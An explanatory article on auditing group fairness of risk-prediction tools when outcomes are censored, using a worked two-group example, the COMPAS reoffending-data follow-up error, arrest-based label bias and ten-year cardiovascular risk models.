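# Measuring group fairness when outcomes take years to observe

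## Which fairness measures need outcomes, and what happens when outcomes are missing

Group fairness is a statistical idea of fairness for systems that make predictions about people. To check it, an auditor divides people into groups, for example by sex, race or age, calculates the same quantity for each group and compares the results. Doctors use such systems to choose who should take a preventive drug, courts to judge who is likely to reoffend, banks to screen loan applicants, and schools to identify pupils who may drop out. Each system uses a person's records to estimate a risk, such as a 12% chance of a heart attack within ten years. Usually the system also flags everyone whose risk is above a cut-off.

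Some comparisons between groups use only the system's flags. Others also use what later happened to people, and only these can show whether the system makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Outcomes for a spam filter are known within hours, but outcomes for a ten-year heart risk score take ten years, during which people move away, change insurer or drop out of the records for unrecorded reasons. The auditor has to decide how to handle these people, and that decision can produce a measured disparity between two groups that the system treats identically.

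### The measures and what they require

Let G be a person's group, either a or b, and let R be their predicted risk. Let D = 1 if the system flags the person, and Y = 1 if the person goes on to have the event. Then P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when the system flags the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

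The true positive rate is the share flagged among people who later have the event. Groups have equal true positive rates when

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who do not have the event, and the condition is the same with Y = 0:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

Positive predictive value turns the question round. It is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event:

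P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

Calibration by group concerns the risks themselves and not the flags. Among people in either group who receive a risk of 10%, about 10% should have the event, and likewise at every other level r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b) = r

Researchers call equal true positive rates alone "equal opportunity", equal true and false positive rates together "equalized odds", and equal positive predictive values "predictive parity".

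Demographic parity is the only one of these measures whose formula does not include the outcome, Y. An auditor can therefore check it on the day a system goes live, which is one reason why *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) uses it as its standard example. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing systems whose inner workings the auditor cannot see, calls access to the true outcome "a strong assumption". Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, sorts fairness measures by whether they need outcomes, and points out that a newly deployed system is applied to people whose outcomes do not exist yet. At that stage equal opportunity and equalized odds are very hard, and often impossible, to compute.

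The outcome-dependent measures also differ in whom the auditor must follow. To calculate positive predictive value, the auditor needs outcomes only for the people the system flagged. True and false positive rates require outcomes for everyone, including the large majority the system did not flag, whose outcomes may not have been recorded.

Demographic parity is not enough on its own because it does not measure mistakes. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in a group will have the event, and that a good system flags 300 people, including 140 of the 200. If a lottery that also flags 300 people replaces the system for this group only, it will catch about 60 of the 200, but demographic parity will not change. Where one group really is at higher risk, flagging groups at equal rates also means passing over people in that group who need attention. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards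 Fair Predictions*, reject the measure for allocating health care for roughly this reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it hard to motivate for predicting reoffending and sets it aside.

So auditors want the outcome-dependent measures, but even with perfect records they cannot expect all of them to come out equal. Chouldechova derives the reason from the definitions. If p is the share of a group that has the event, PPV the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, then within any group

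FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have different event rates but the same positive predictive value, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives the example of a test that catches 80% of events and wrongly flags 20% of people without the event. Its positive predictive value is 50% in a group where 20% of people have the event, and about 63% in a group where 30% do. Keeping the value at 50% in the second group would raise that group's false positive rate to about 39%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for risk scores. A score can be calibrated in both groups, have the same average in both groups among people with the event, and have the same average in both groups among people without it only if prediction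 is perfect or the groups have equal event rates. A similar limit applies when these conditions hold only approximately.

Event rates can differ between groups. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) followed 6,098 Americans for heart attacks and strokes. The ten-year rates ranged from 3.4% among Chinese American participants to 6.8% among Hispanic participants. Unequal positive predictive values therefore don't by themselves show a fault in the system, because the gap may come from different event rates. Missing outcomes make this harder to check because they distort the measured event rates.

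### Horizons, leavers and stand-ins

Every outcome in the formulas above has a horizon, the period after the prediction within which the event must happen to count. In a heart model with a ten-year horizon, a heart attack in year eleven counts as no heart attack. In *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022) accept fairness checks at a single fixed horizon if it coincides with the moment at which people make decisions, but they say it generally does not.

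Right censoring means that observation stops before either the event or the end of the horizon, so the final outcome is unknown. For example, if a tenant moves out while a three-year-old light bulb is still working, she knows only that it lasted at least three years. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* (2025) describes two ways this happens with patients. Some join a study so late that it ends before their horizon does, and others leave early.

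Leaving is not a marginal matter. Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, drew 86,360 patients with newly diagnosed and treated depression from a large US database of medical records and looked for three years of follow-up. For 60.5% of them the three years were incomplete. The reasons they list are ordinary ones: people change insurance, move out of the area that the database covers, or die. (Death from some other cause is a special case, a competing risk, because the event can then no longer happen.)

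If someone has a heart attack in year two, their ten-year outcome is known from then on, even if their records stop. Confirming that someone had no heart attack requires following them to the end of year ten, so the outcome of anyone who leaves at year five without one is unknown. When many people leave early, events are therefore overrepresented among the people whose outcomes are known.

Auditors who cannot wait for the final outcome sometimes use a different one. A surrogate outcome is an earlier event or measurement used in place of the final one, as when a driving instructor judges students by a mock test because the real test is months away. A proxy outcome is any recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, whether or not it comes earlier. For example, a restaurant owner might count complaints to estimate how many bad meals the kitchen served. If regulars complain and tourists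 just leave, tourists will seem to have eaten better. This is label bias, which means that the recorded outcome relates to the real one differently in the two groups. Surrogates can have the same problem. Sometimes the outcome exists for only part of the population by design, as when a bank sees repayment only from the applicants it approved (selective labels).

### An audit that ends in 2036

If a hospital starts using a ten-year heart risk model in 2026, follow-up ends in 2036 for its first patients and in 2039 for patients scored in 2029. Until 2036, the hospital cannot confirm that any patient has gone ten years without an event, so the false positive rate has no complete denominator. A few patients flagged as high risk will have events before then, but the hospital cannot yet calculate the ten-year true positive rate either.

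A model may be replaced before the outcomes it predicts can be observed. In the United States, the standard tool for predicting cardiovascular risk was the Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013. An audit of their ten-year predictions that began with the first patients that year would have ended in 2023, when the American Heart Association introduced a successor, PREVENT. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), a commentary on the new American cholesterol guideline, explains that the guideline now replaces the older equations with PREVENT for adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease. British models have been replaced at a similar pace. The first QRISK model dates from 2007 and QRISK3 from 2017, and *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* presented another, QR4, in 2024. PREVENT can also estimate thirty-year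 risk, and a full audit of the thirty-year estimates that doctors give patients in 2026 would end in 2056.

When outcomes are missing, researchers usually run the new model on past patients whose outcomes are already known. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues tested PREVENT this way on people who had enrolled in a heart study between 2000 and 2002. This approach is sensible and gives a ten-year answer at once, but the answer concerns Americans who were 45 to 84 years old at the turn of the century and received the treatments of that time. Old records also lack some of the inputs that new models use. The full version of PREVENT uses a measure of long-term blood sugar, which the study had not collected at its first examination, so the researchers used the value from the second examination as if it came from the first. A fairness result from the old cohort carries over to the patients of 2026 only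 if the relation between predicted risk and outcome has stayed the same in each group, and nobody can check that before the new outcomes arrive.

### Two groups, one model, two wrong answers

Suppose the ten years have passed, and the only remaining problem is that some people left. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In each group, 200 people have the event, 20 per year, and 800 do not. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the people who have the event and 20% of those who do not.

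Nobody leaves group A. The model flags 0.7 × 200 = 140 people who have the event and 0.2 × 800 = 160 who do not, or 300 in total. The positive predictive value is 140/300, or 46.7%. The calculation would be the same for group B if everyone in it had stayed.

At the end of year five, 100 people in B have had the event and 900 have not. Of those 900, 40% (360 people) now leave, regardless of their risk. Of the same 900, 100 would have the event in years six to ten and 800 would never have it. The leavers therefore include 0.4 × 100 = 40 people who would have the event and 0.4 × 800 = 320 who would not, but the auditor cannot tell which are which.

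One rule is to keep only the people whose status is known. That leaves 160 events (all 100 early ones and 60 of the late ones) and 800 − 320 = 480 non-events. The model flagged 0.7 × 160 = 112 of the events and 0.2 × 480 = 96 of the non-events, so positive predictive value in B is now 112/(112 + 96) = 112/208, or 53.8%.

Another rule is to keep everyone and count the leavers as event-free, since they have no recorded event. This restores Group B's 1,000 people and 300 flags, but only 112 of the flagged people have a recorded event, so positive predictive value is 112/300, or 37.3%. The other 188 flags count as false alarms: 96 on people who stayed and had no event, 64 on leavers who would not have had one, and 28 on leavers who would have.

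| | Group A, or B with nobody missing | B, known status only | B, leavers counted as event-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 640 | 1,000 |
| Events | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Non-events | 800 | 480 | 840 |
| Flagged, with event | 140 | 112 | 112 |
| Flagged, without event | 160 | 96 | 188 |
| Share flagged | 30.0% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| True positive rate | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| False positive rate | 20.0% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
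| Positive predictive value | 46.7% | 53.8% | 37.3% |

The model is the same in every column. An auditor who drops the leavers reports that a flag is about seven percentage points more reliable in B than in A, while one who counts them as event-free reports that it is about nine points less reliable. Which group seems disadvantaged depends on whether people want the flag. Paulus and Kent distinguish flags that people want, such as a place in a scarce treatment programme, from flags they would rather avoid, such as a screening for child abuse. If the flag is unwelcome, the low figure of 37.3% makes B look like the group that suffers more false alarms. If it is a benefit, the same figure makes B look favoured. In both cases, the two rules disagree about which group is disadvantaged, although neither group is.

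Chouldechova's equation explains the shift. The true event rate is 20% in both groups, but missing outcomes make the groups appear to differ. The rate in B comes out as 160/640 = 25% if the auditor drops the leavers, and as 16% if the auditor counts them as event-free. With p = 0.25, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, the equation gives a positive predictive value of 53.8%. Missing outcomes also distort calibration. A model that gave every flagged person a risk of 46.7% would be exactly right in both groups, but it would appear to underestimate risk in B if the leavers were dropped and to overestimate it if they were counted as event-free. Demographic parity needs no outcomes, but an auditor who drops the leavers before computing it will find that the model flags 32.5% of B and 30% of A.

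The true positive rate stays at 70% throughout only because the model flags early and late events equally often. Suppose instead that it flags 90% of the events in years one to five and 50% of those in years six to ten, which is plausible because a heart attack next year is easier to foresee than one in nine years' time. Over the whole ten years it still catches 90 + 50 = 140 of 200 events, or 70%, in both groups. But in B the auditor sees all 100 early events and only 60 of the late ones, so the measured rate is (90 + 30)/160 = 75%. B now appears to have the better true positive rate as well, although the model works the same way in both groups. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights for the evaluation of survival prediction* (2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms: people whose events come late are more likely to leave before they have them, so a sample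 without the leavers contains too high a proportion of early events.

Simulations by Reps and colleagues support this arithmetic. They filled in the missing outcomes of patients with depression, then removed some of the follow-up and trained models under different rules for handling the loss. Dropping people who left without an event, while keeping those who had one first, made the models overestimate risk substantially. Counting those who left as event-free made the models underestimate it slightly. When loss was random, the choice of rule had little effect on how well the models ranked patients, but the predicted risks became less accurate once more than about 30% of patients were missing. The example shows the same pattern, since its error rates hardly change but its positive predictive value does. When the simulation made the sickest patients leave, ranking suffered as well. With half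 of the patients gone, the model trained without the event-free leavers scored 0.84 on its own training data and 0.61 on patients with complete follow-up, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study was about building models and did not compare groups. But if such rules can distort results for a whole population, they will distort them more for one group than another whenever one group loses more people.

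A third rule, which drops everyone who left, including people who had already had the event, did better in those simulations. In the example, if 40% of the 100 people in B with early events had also left, this rule would keep 120 events and 480 non-events, and the positive predictive value would be 84/(84 + 96), or 46.7%, which is the correct value. But the rule works only if people leave at the same rate after an event as without one. A person who dies of a heart attack in year three does not have ten years of records, so an auditor who applied the rule strictly would be measuring how well the model predicts heart attacks that people survive.

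Wang and colleagues warn that excluding censored people and treating them as event-free both lead to significant bias, and Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, criticize earlier fairness measures for ignoring censoring information. In group B, 92 of the people the model flagged left before their outcomes were known. If none of the 92 had the event, the positive predictive value is 112/300, or 37.3%, and if all of them did, it is 204/300, or 68%. Group A's 46.7% lies between the two, so the records alone cannot show which group has the higher value. To find out, the auditor has to assume something about why people left. In the example, people left regardless of risk, so giving extra weight to those who stayed would correct the figure. With real patients, the auditor would be guessing that this is true of people whom nobody can observe.

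Another option is the concordance index, which uses the years before a person left the study. It is the share of pairs of people in which the one who had the event sooner also had the higher predicted risk. A woman who left at year five without a heart attack can still be paired with a man who had one in year three, because his certainly came first. Zhang and Weiss compare this share between groups. Wang and colleagues also form pairs across groups, to see whether a model ranks members of one group too low against members of the other. Both approaches use information that the two naive rules discard or misuse, but they measure only ranking. If every predicted risk in group B were halved, the order of people within B would stay the same, even though someone previously given a risk of 20% would now be given 10%.

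## COMPAS and the two-year reoffending window

Keeping only people whose status is known made flags look too reliable in the two-group example, and the same rule shaped the data behind the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness. That dispute is about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it, and American judges, probation officers and parole officers use it. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, usually answer its questionnaire within a day of entering jail. The software then gives them scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

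### The audit and the reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the American news organisation audited the tool in 2016. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release while awaiting trial. They then searched court records up to 1 April 2016 for new arrests. A person counted as a reoffender if a new offence led to an arrest within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. The reporters took the two-year window from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners.

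ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and compared the mistakes by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score (the false positive rate). Among reoffenders, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score (the false negative rate). The tool's mistakes therefore tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones, and the reporters concluded that it was biased.

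Northpointe disputed this, first in a letter that ProPublica reported in its original story and then in a full reply by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. The reply compared how often Black and white defendants with the same label went on to reoffend. The groups looked similar, with new arrests for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who had a medium or high score. A judge needs this rate, called the positive predictive value, to know what a label means. A defendant who stays out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that the tool labels someone who will not reoffend as a risk.

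*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sums up the usual verdict that both sides were right about different measures. Chouldechova's equation implies that these measures conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. In the audit's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years, but those rates were wrong.

### The 998 extra reoffenders

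Because the records ended on 1 April 2016, only people screened by 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up. ProPublica wrote that it had removed people with less than two years of information. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the number of defendants by screening date and found that ProPublica had removed such people only if they had no new arrest. ProPublica kept anyone who had been observed for two years or had reoffended within two years. As a result, the file contains 998 people screened after 1 April 2014, all of them reoffenders.

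The mistake is easy to make because each of the 998 outcomes is correct, just as a heart attack in year two settles a ten-year outcome. But the two-year file leaves out people screened in the same weeks who were not rearrested. Before this step, the data included 3,473 people with a new arrest at some point and 6,858 without one. The two-year file kept 3,471 of those with a new arrest but only 3,743 of those without one.

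Once Barenstein removed the 998 people, the two-year reoffending rate fell from 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214) to 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216). He checked the result with a Kaplan-Meier curve, a standard method that counts each person for as long as they remain under observation, without dropping anyone. It gave a two-year rate of 34% in the full data, 46% in the original two-year file and 37% in the corrected one. His correction is imperfect because ProPublica didn't count time in jail as follow-up, and so also dropped some people screened before April 2014 who had no new arrest but had spent much of the period locked up. This seems to matter little, since an earlier cut-off of 15 January 2014 gives a rate of 36.3%.

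Barenstein also reports his corrected counts by race, from which all the disputed measures follow:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
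| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| Low score, but new arrest | 35.0% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only among people with no new arrest within two years, and none of the 998 is in that group. For Black defendants, it is 805 out of 1,795 in both files.

COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 62.4% of the 998 and 62.7% of the reoffenders who belonged in the file, so the correction hardly changes the overall false negative rate, which is calculated only among reoffenders. A larger difference between the two groups could have changed it a good deal. The 998 all reoffended fairly quickly, since their records stopped less than two years after screening, and a tool that spotted quick reoffenders more easily than slow ones would have had too low a false negative rate before the correction. Among white defendants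 the difference was a little larger, 54% of the 998 against 51% of the other reoffenders, so their false negative rate rises by a point after the correction.

Predictive values mix reoffenders with everyone else, so they depend directly on how many reoffenders the file contains. Chouldechova's equation, rearranged but with the same symbols, shows this:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

For all defendants together, TPR/FPR is about 1.94 in both files. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), are 0.82 in the original file and 0.57 in the corrected one. Multiplying these odds by TPR/FPR gives the odds of reoffending among people with a medium or high score, which are 1.59 and 1.10, or predictive values of 61% and 52%. The tool therefore distinguishes reoffenders from others equally well in both files, but in the corrected file almost half of the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest.

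The error therefore affects Northpointe's side of the argument much more than ProPublica's. The gap in false positive rates, which made the story famous, stays at 21 percentage points. The gap in positive predictive values grows from 3.8 points to 6.0, because the error had inflated the number of white reoffenders by 50% and of Black reoffenders by 41%. The 95% confidence interval for this gap is about 0 to 8 points with the original counts and about 2 to 10 with the corrected ones, which makes the gap harder to attribute to chance. Northpointe used the same file in its reply and, as Barenstein points out, missed the mistake.

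This doesn't strengthen the charge of bias against Black defendants, though. In the corrected figures, Black defendants had new arrests more often than white defendants, both among those with medium or high scores and among those with low scores. If anything, the tool underestimated the risk of arrest for Black defendants relative to white ones. Barenstein thinks the mistake may have limited practical importance, because Northpointe is unlikely to have made a similar one when it built the tool.

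The follow-up can also change the findings even when it contains no mistakes. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, used the release and arrest dates of 8,690 Broward defendants and followed each person until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason or the end of the records. Within each risk category, they compared the arrests in each racial group with the number expected if both groups had the same rate at every point in time. They found no significant difference for medium and high scores. Among people with low scores, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often, and the gap became statistically detectable about nine months after release. It eventually reached 6.5 percentage points, and a difference remained among people with identical scores.

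A six-month audit would therefore have found no significant gap, while a two-year audit of the same people and scores would have found one. The groups start to diverge before the nine-month mark, but a test can detect a small difference only after enough arrests. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release may explain the gap, but they also mention differences in how intensively police enforce the law. Their data cannot separate the two explanations because new arrests are the only outcome recorded.

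### Arrests are not offences

The COMPAS dispute was about reoffending, but the records contain arrests. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and police can arrest people who have done nothing. If these errors are more common in one group, an audit that uses arrests can reach the wrong conclusion about reoffending, even when follow-up is complete. Waiting longer does not solve this, because offences that police never discover do not enter the records.

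*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists further mismatches. The decision in Broward County was whether to release someone until trial, but the two-year window also counts arrests after the case had closed. Judges also detain some defendants, who cannot be rearrested while in jail, so outcomes are missing for a group the courts selected.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how large the errors in arrest data would have to be to change the verdict on COMPAS, without assuming that they knew the true errors. They call people who reoffend without being arrested hidden recidivists. To simplify the calculation, they assume that police arrest nobody wrongly and that only white defendants include hidden recidivists. The number of hidden recidivists can then also stand for the extra hidden reoffending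 among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

In the original file, the two groups would have equal reoffending rates if 12% of white defendants, or 294 people, were hidden recidivists. Many people would expect the racial disparities in errors to disappear in that case, since unequal rates are the usual explanation for them. The result depends on what scores the 294 had received. Putting ProPublica's counts through the formulas gives this range:

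| White defendants | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| No hidden recidivist scored medium or high | 29.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 23.5% of them did, like white defendants with no new arrest | 23.5% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| 52% of them did, like white defendants with a new arrest | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| All of them did | 4.6% | 36.6% | 93.6% |
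| *Black defendants, as recorded* | *44.8%* | *28.0%* | *63.0%* |

In every row, white defendants still have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if fewer than 23.5% of the hidden recidivists had medium or high scores, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if more than 52% did. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one gap must be larger than it appears in the arrest data. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists, the disparities would be greater than in the arrest data. ProPublica's finding about error rates holds up well under this test, but Northpointe's finding about predictive values does not, because a modest amount of hidden reoffending among white defendants with high scores would make those scores much more reliable for white defendants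 than for Black defendants.

Calibration is fragile too. In the arrest data, the tool passes a standard test of whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of race. Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail if 20 of the 2,454 white defendants were hidden recidivists and all 20 had a score of 8. They chose this worst case to break the test. When they allowed at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score to be hidden, 30 people were enough. In a second test, based on regression, the tool could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, and would probably fail at 7%, whatever their scores.

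Because of the same uncertainty, a tool that looks unfair may be fair. Fogliato and colleagues also built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data. At the same score, white offenders had fewer new arrests than Black offenders, so the score seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But the score could pass the calibration test if police had missed 1,001 reoffenders among the 31,607 white offenders, or 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended. An error of that size would not be surprising in crime statistics, and correcting the score for the apparent unfairness could then make it less fair.

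These calculations show how large an error would have to be to matter, but not whether the error exists or which group it affects. For drug crimes, there is good reason to suspect that arrests overstate the difference between Black and white offending. Surveys that Fogliato and colleagues cite suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the pattern is different. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent offences with one victim and one offender that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender, the opposite of the assumption in the hidden recidivist calculation.

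Much of that difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but combining the two cities produces a 15-point gap. An audit that pools several police forces can therefore find a racial difference in "reoffending" that partly reflects how many cases each force solves. Broward is a single county and Florida was not among the 16 states, so the 14-point gap can't be assumed to apply to COMPAS. The data also leave out unreported crimes. But they undermine the common advice to audit against violent arrests, which assumes that these arrests are nearly unbiased.

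### When more information makes the tool worse

Errors in arrest data also affect which information developers should give a model. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding information can make predictions worse when the model learns from arrests but people want it to predict offences. This is an exception to the usual advice to include everything that might help, since a model can ignore whatever turns out to be useless.

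Suppose two men of the same age each have three previous arrests, and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to be arrested three times there, so he has probably committed fewer crimes than the other man. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, he is also less likely to offend in future. But he is more likely to be arrested, because more police are around. A model that uses his neighbourhood as an input will correctly raise his predicted risk of arrest, but if a judge reads this as his risk of offending, the change is in the wrong direction.

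Let Y be offending, Y′ arrest, X the information already in the model and Z the extra item. When the model's prediction depends linearly on Z, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as good if, among people with the same X,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

The item should be left out if it predicts more arrests but fewer offences, or the reverse. If arrests differ from offences only by random noise unrelated to X and Z, the usual advice holds and adding information does no harm.

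A developer can estimate the second covariance from records but not the first, because the records do not contain offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore used 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county and simulated the offending. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The smaller model predicted simulated offending better when people arrested in such areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, and the larger model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Whether a real tool should leave out neighbourhood therefore depends on how neighbourhood relates to offending among people with the same age and record, which developers have to assume. An audit against arrests would not reveal a wrong assumption, because adding neighbourhood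 appears to improve the model when arrests are the outcome.

Policing can also distort the information that goes into a tool. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) constructs an example with two groups, in each of which 3% of people will commit violence. Violent people have the same risk factors in both groups, but more of the harmless people have them in the more heavily policed group, as would happen if a past arrest counted as a risk factor. The same classifier has a positive predictive value above 50% in the less policed group and 11% in the other. The outcomes in this example are correct, and the tool really is less reliable for the more heavily policed group.

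### Use of the uncorrected file in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the uncorrected data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, an October 2026 paper on classifiers that may decline to decide, applies ProPublica's screening rules and gets 6,172 people, of whom 2,809, or 45.5%, reoffended within two years. ProPublica reported the same numbers for one of its samples in 2016. Using the uncorrected data probably has little effect on the paper's results, because it calculates its two main measures separately among reoffenders and among everyone else, like false negative and false positive rates.

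*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* also includes a test on real data, which is more exposed to data errors than the paper's example. The paper's argument is about how positive predictive value depends on the base rate, and the test takes its base rate of 17.3% from ProPublica's file of 4,743 people for violent reoffending. According to Barenstein, ProPublica's violent files have the same follow-up error. This file also leaves out everyone whose new offence was not violent, although they should count as people who did not reoffend violently. Both errors inflate the measured rate of violent reoffending.

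Other papers identify their file less clearly. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) describes the data as balanced between people who did and did not reoffend, which fits a reoffending rate of 45% better than one of 36%. It acknowledges heavy criticism of the dataset and uses it only for comparison with earlier work. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) also calls the data widely used and widely criticised before analysing them. The need for comparison helps keep the old file in use, because researchers who correct it can no longer compare their results with those of earlier papers.

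*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) changed the data for its parole experiment because of concerns about bias. It made copies of each criminal history, varied only characteristics such as race, and gave every copy the same outcome. This removes differences between groups from the sample, but the shared outcome is still the recorded one, including any errors.

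Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using such data as a general benchmark, and the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also identifies several limits to its continued use as one. One line of code can correct the follow-up by removing everyone screened after 1 April 2014, but no similar fix exists for the difference between arrests and offences.

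## Heart and stroke risk over ten years

Doctors who prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, rely on predictions of heart attack and stroke risk over ten years, compared with two years in Broward County. Patients usually take statins for years, and most would not have had a heart attack or stroke without them. Doctors therefore offer the drugs to people whose risk is high enough for the likely benefit to outweigh the side effects and inconvenience.

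Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket version of the 2026 American guideline, uses PREVENT's ten-year risk estimate to place adults without known cardiovascular disease in one of four bands: low (below 3%), borderline (3% to just under 5%), intermediate (5% to just under 10%) and high (10% or more). PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older Pooled Cohort Equations, so a 3% cut-off now identifies about as many people to consider for a statin as a 5% cut-off did before. Ten-year risk is no longer the only basis for prescribing one. A study described in the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) found that nearly 25 million more American adults are eligible than under the previous guideline, with the largest increase among middle-aged people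 who have a low ten-year risk but a raised thirty-year risk.

The bands are so narrow that a small error in estimated risk can put a person in the wrong one. If a model estimates one group's risk at two-thirds of its true value, a member with a 4% risk gets an estimate of 2.7% and is placed in the low band instead of the borderline one. To detect this, an auditor has to compare predicted risks with ten-year event rates in each group, but health records rarely follow everyone for that long because people move away or change insurer.

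Researchers often exclude people whose outcomes are unknown. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (2026) used data from the long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, and excluded anyone whose 15-year outcome could not be determined. Of the remaining 3,781 people, 630 (16.7%) developed coronary heart disease. As in the two-group example, these exclusions inflate the event rate, so 16.7% is probably too high, by an amount that depends on how many people left the study.

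Another solution is a shorter horizon. *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information* (2022) assessed statin risk equations on five-year risk. In the two-group example, nobody leaves before the end of year five, so a five-year audit would have complete data. But it could still find a disparity that a ten-year audit would not. A third group might have the same 200 events and the same flags as group A, but with only 50 of the events in the first five years, compared with 100 in A. After five years, 70 of A's 300 flagged people would have had the event (23.3%), but only 35 of the third group's 300 (11.7%). Flags would look half as reliable in the third group, although after ten years they would be equally reliable in both.

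### Weighting the people who stay

Inverse probability of censoring weighting keeps the ten-year horizon and weights the people who stayed so that they also represent those who left. Let T be the time of a person's event, U the time they leave the records, h the horizon, and m the earlier of T and h. An auditor knows the person's outcome if they are still under observation at m, and G(m) is the probability that they are.

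Everyone whose outcome is known gets the weight 1/G(m), and everyone else gets the weight 0. If leaving has nothing to do with risk, a person's average weight is

G(m) × 1/G(m) + (1 − G(m)) × 0 = 1

The weighting makes each person count once on average, whether their event comes early, late or never. As a result, any weighted total, such as the number of flagged people who have the event, on average equals the total the auditor would have found if nobody had left.

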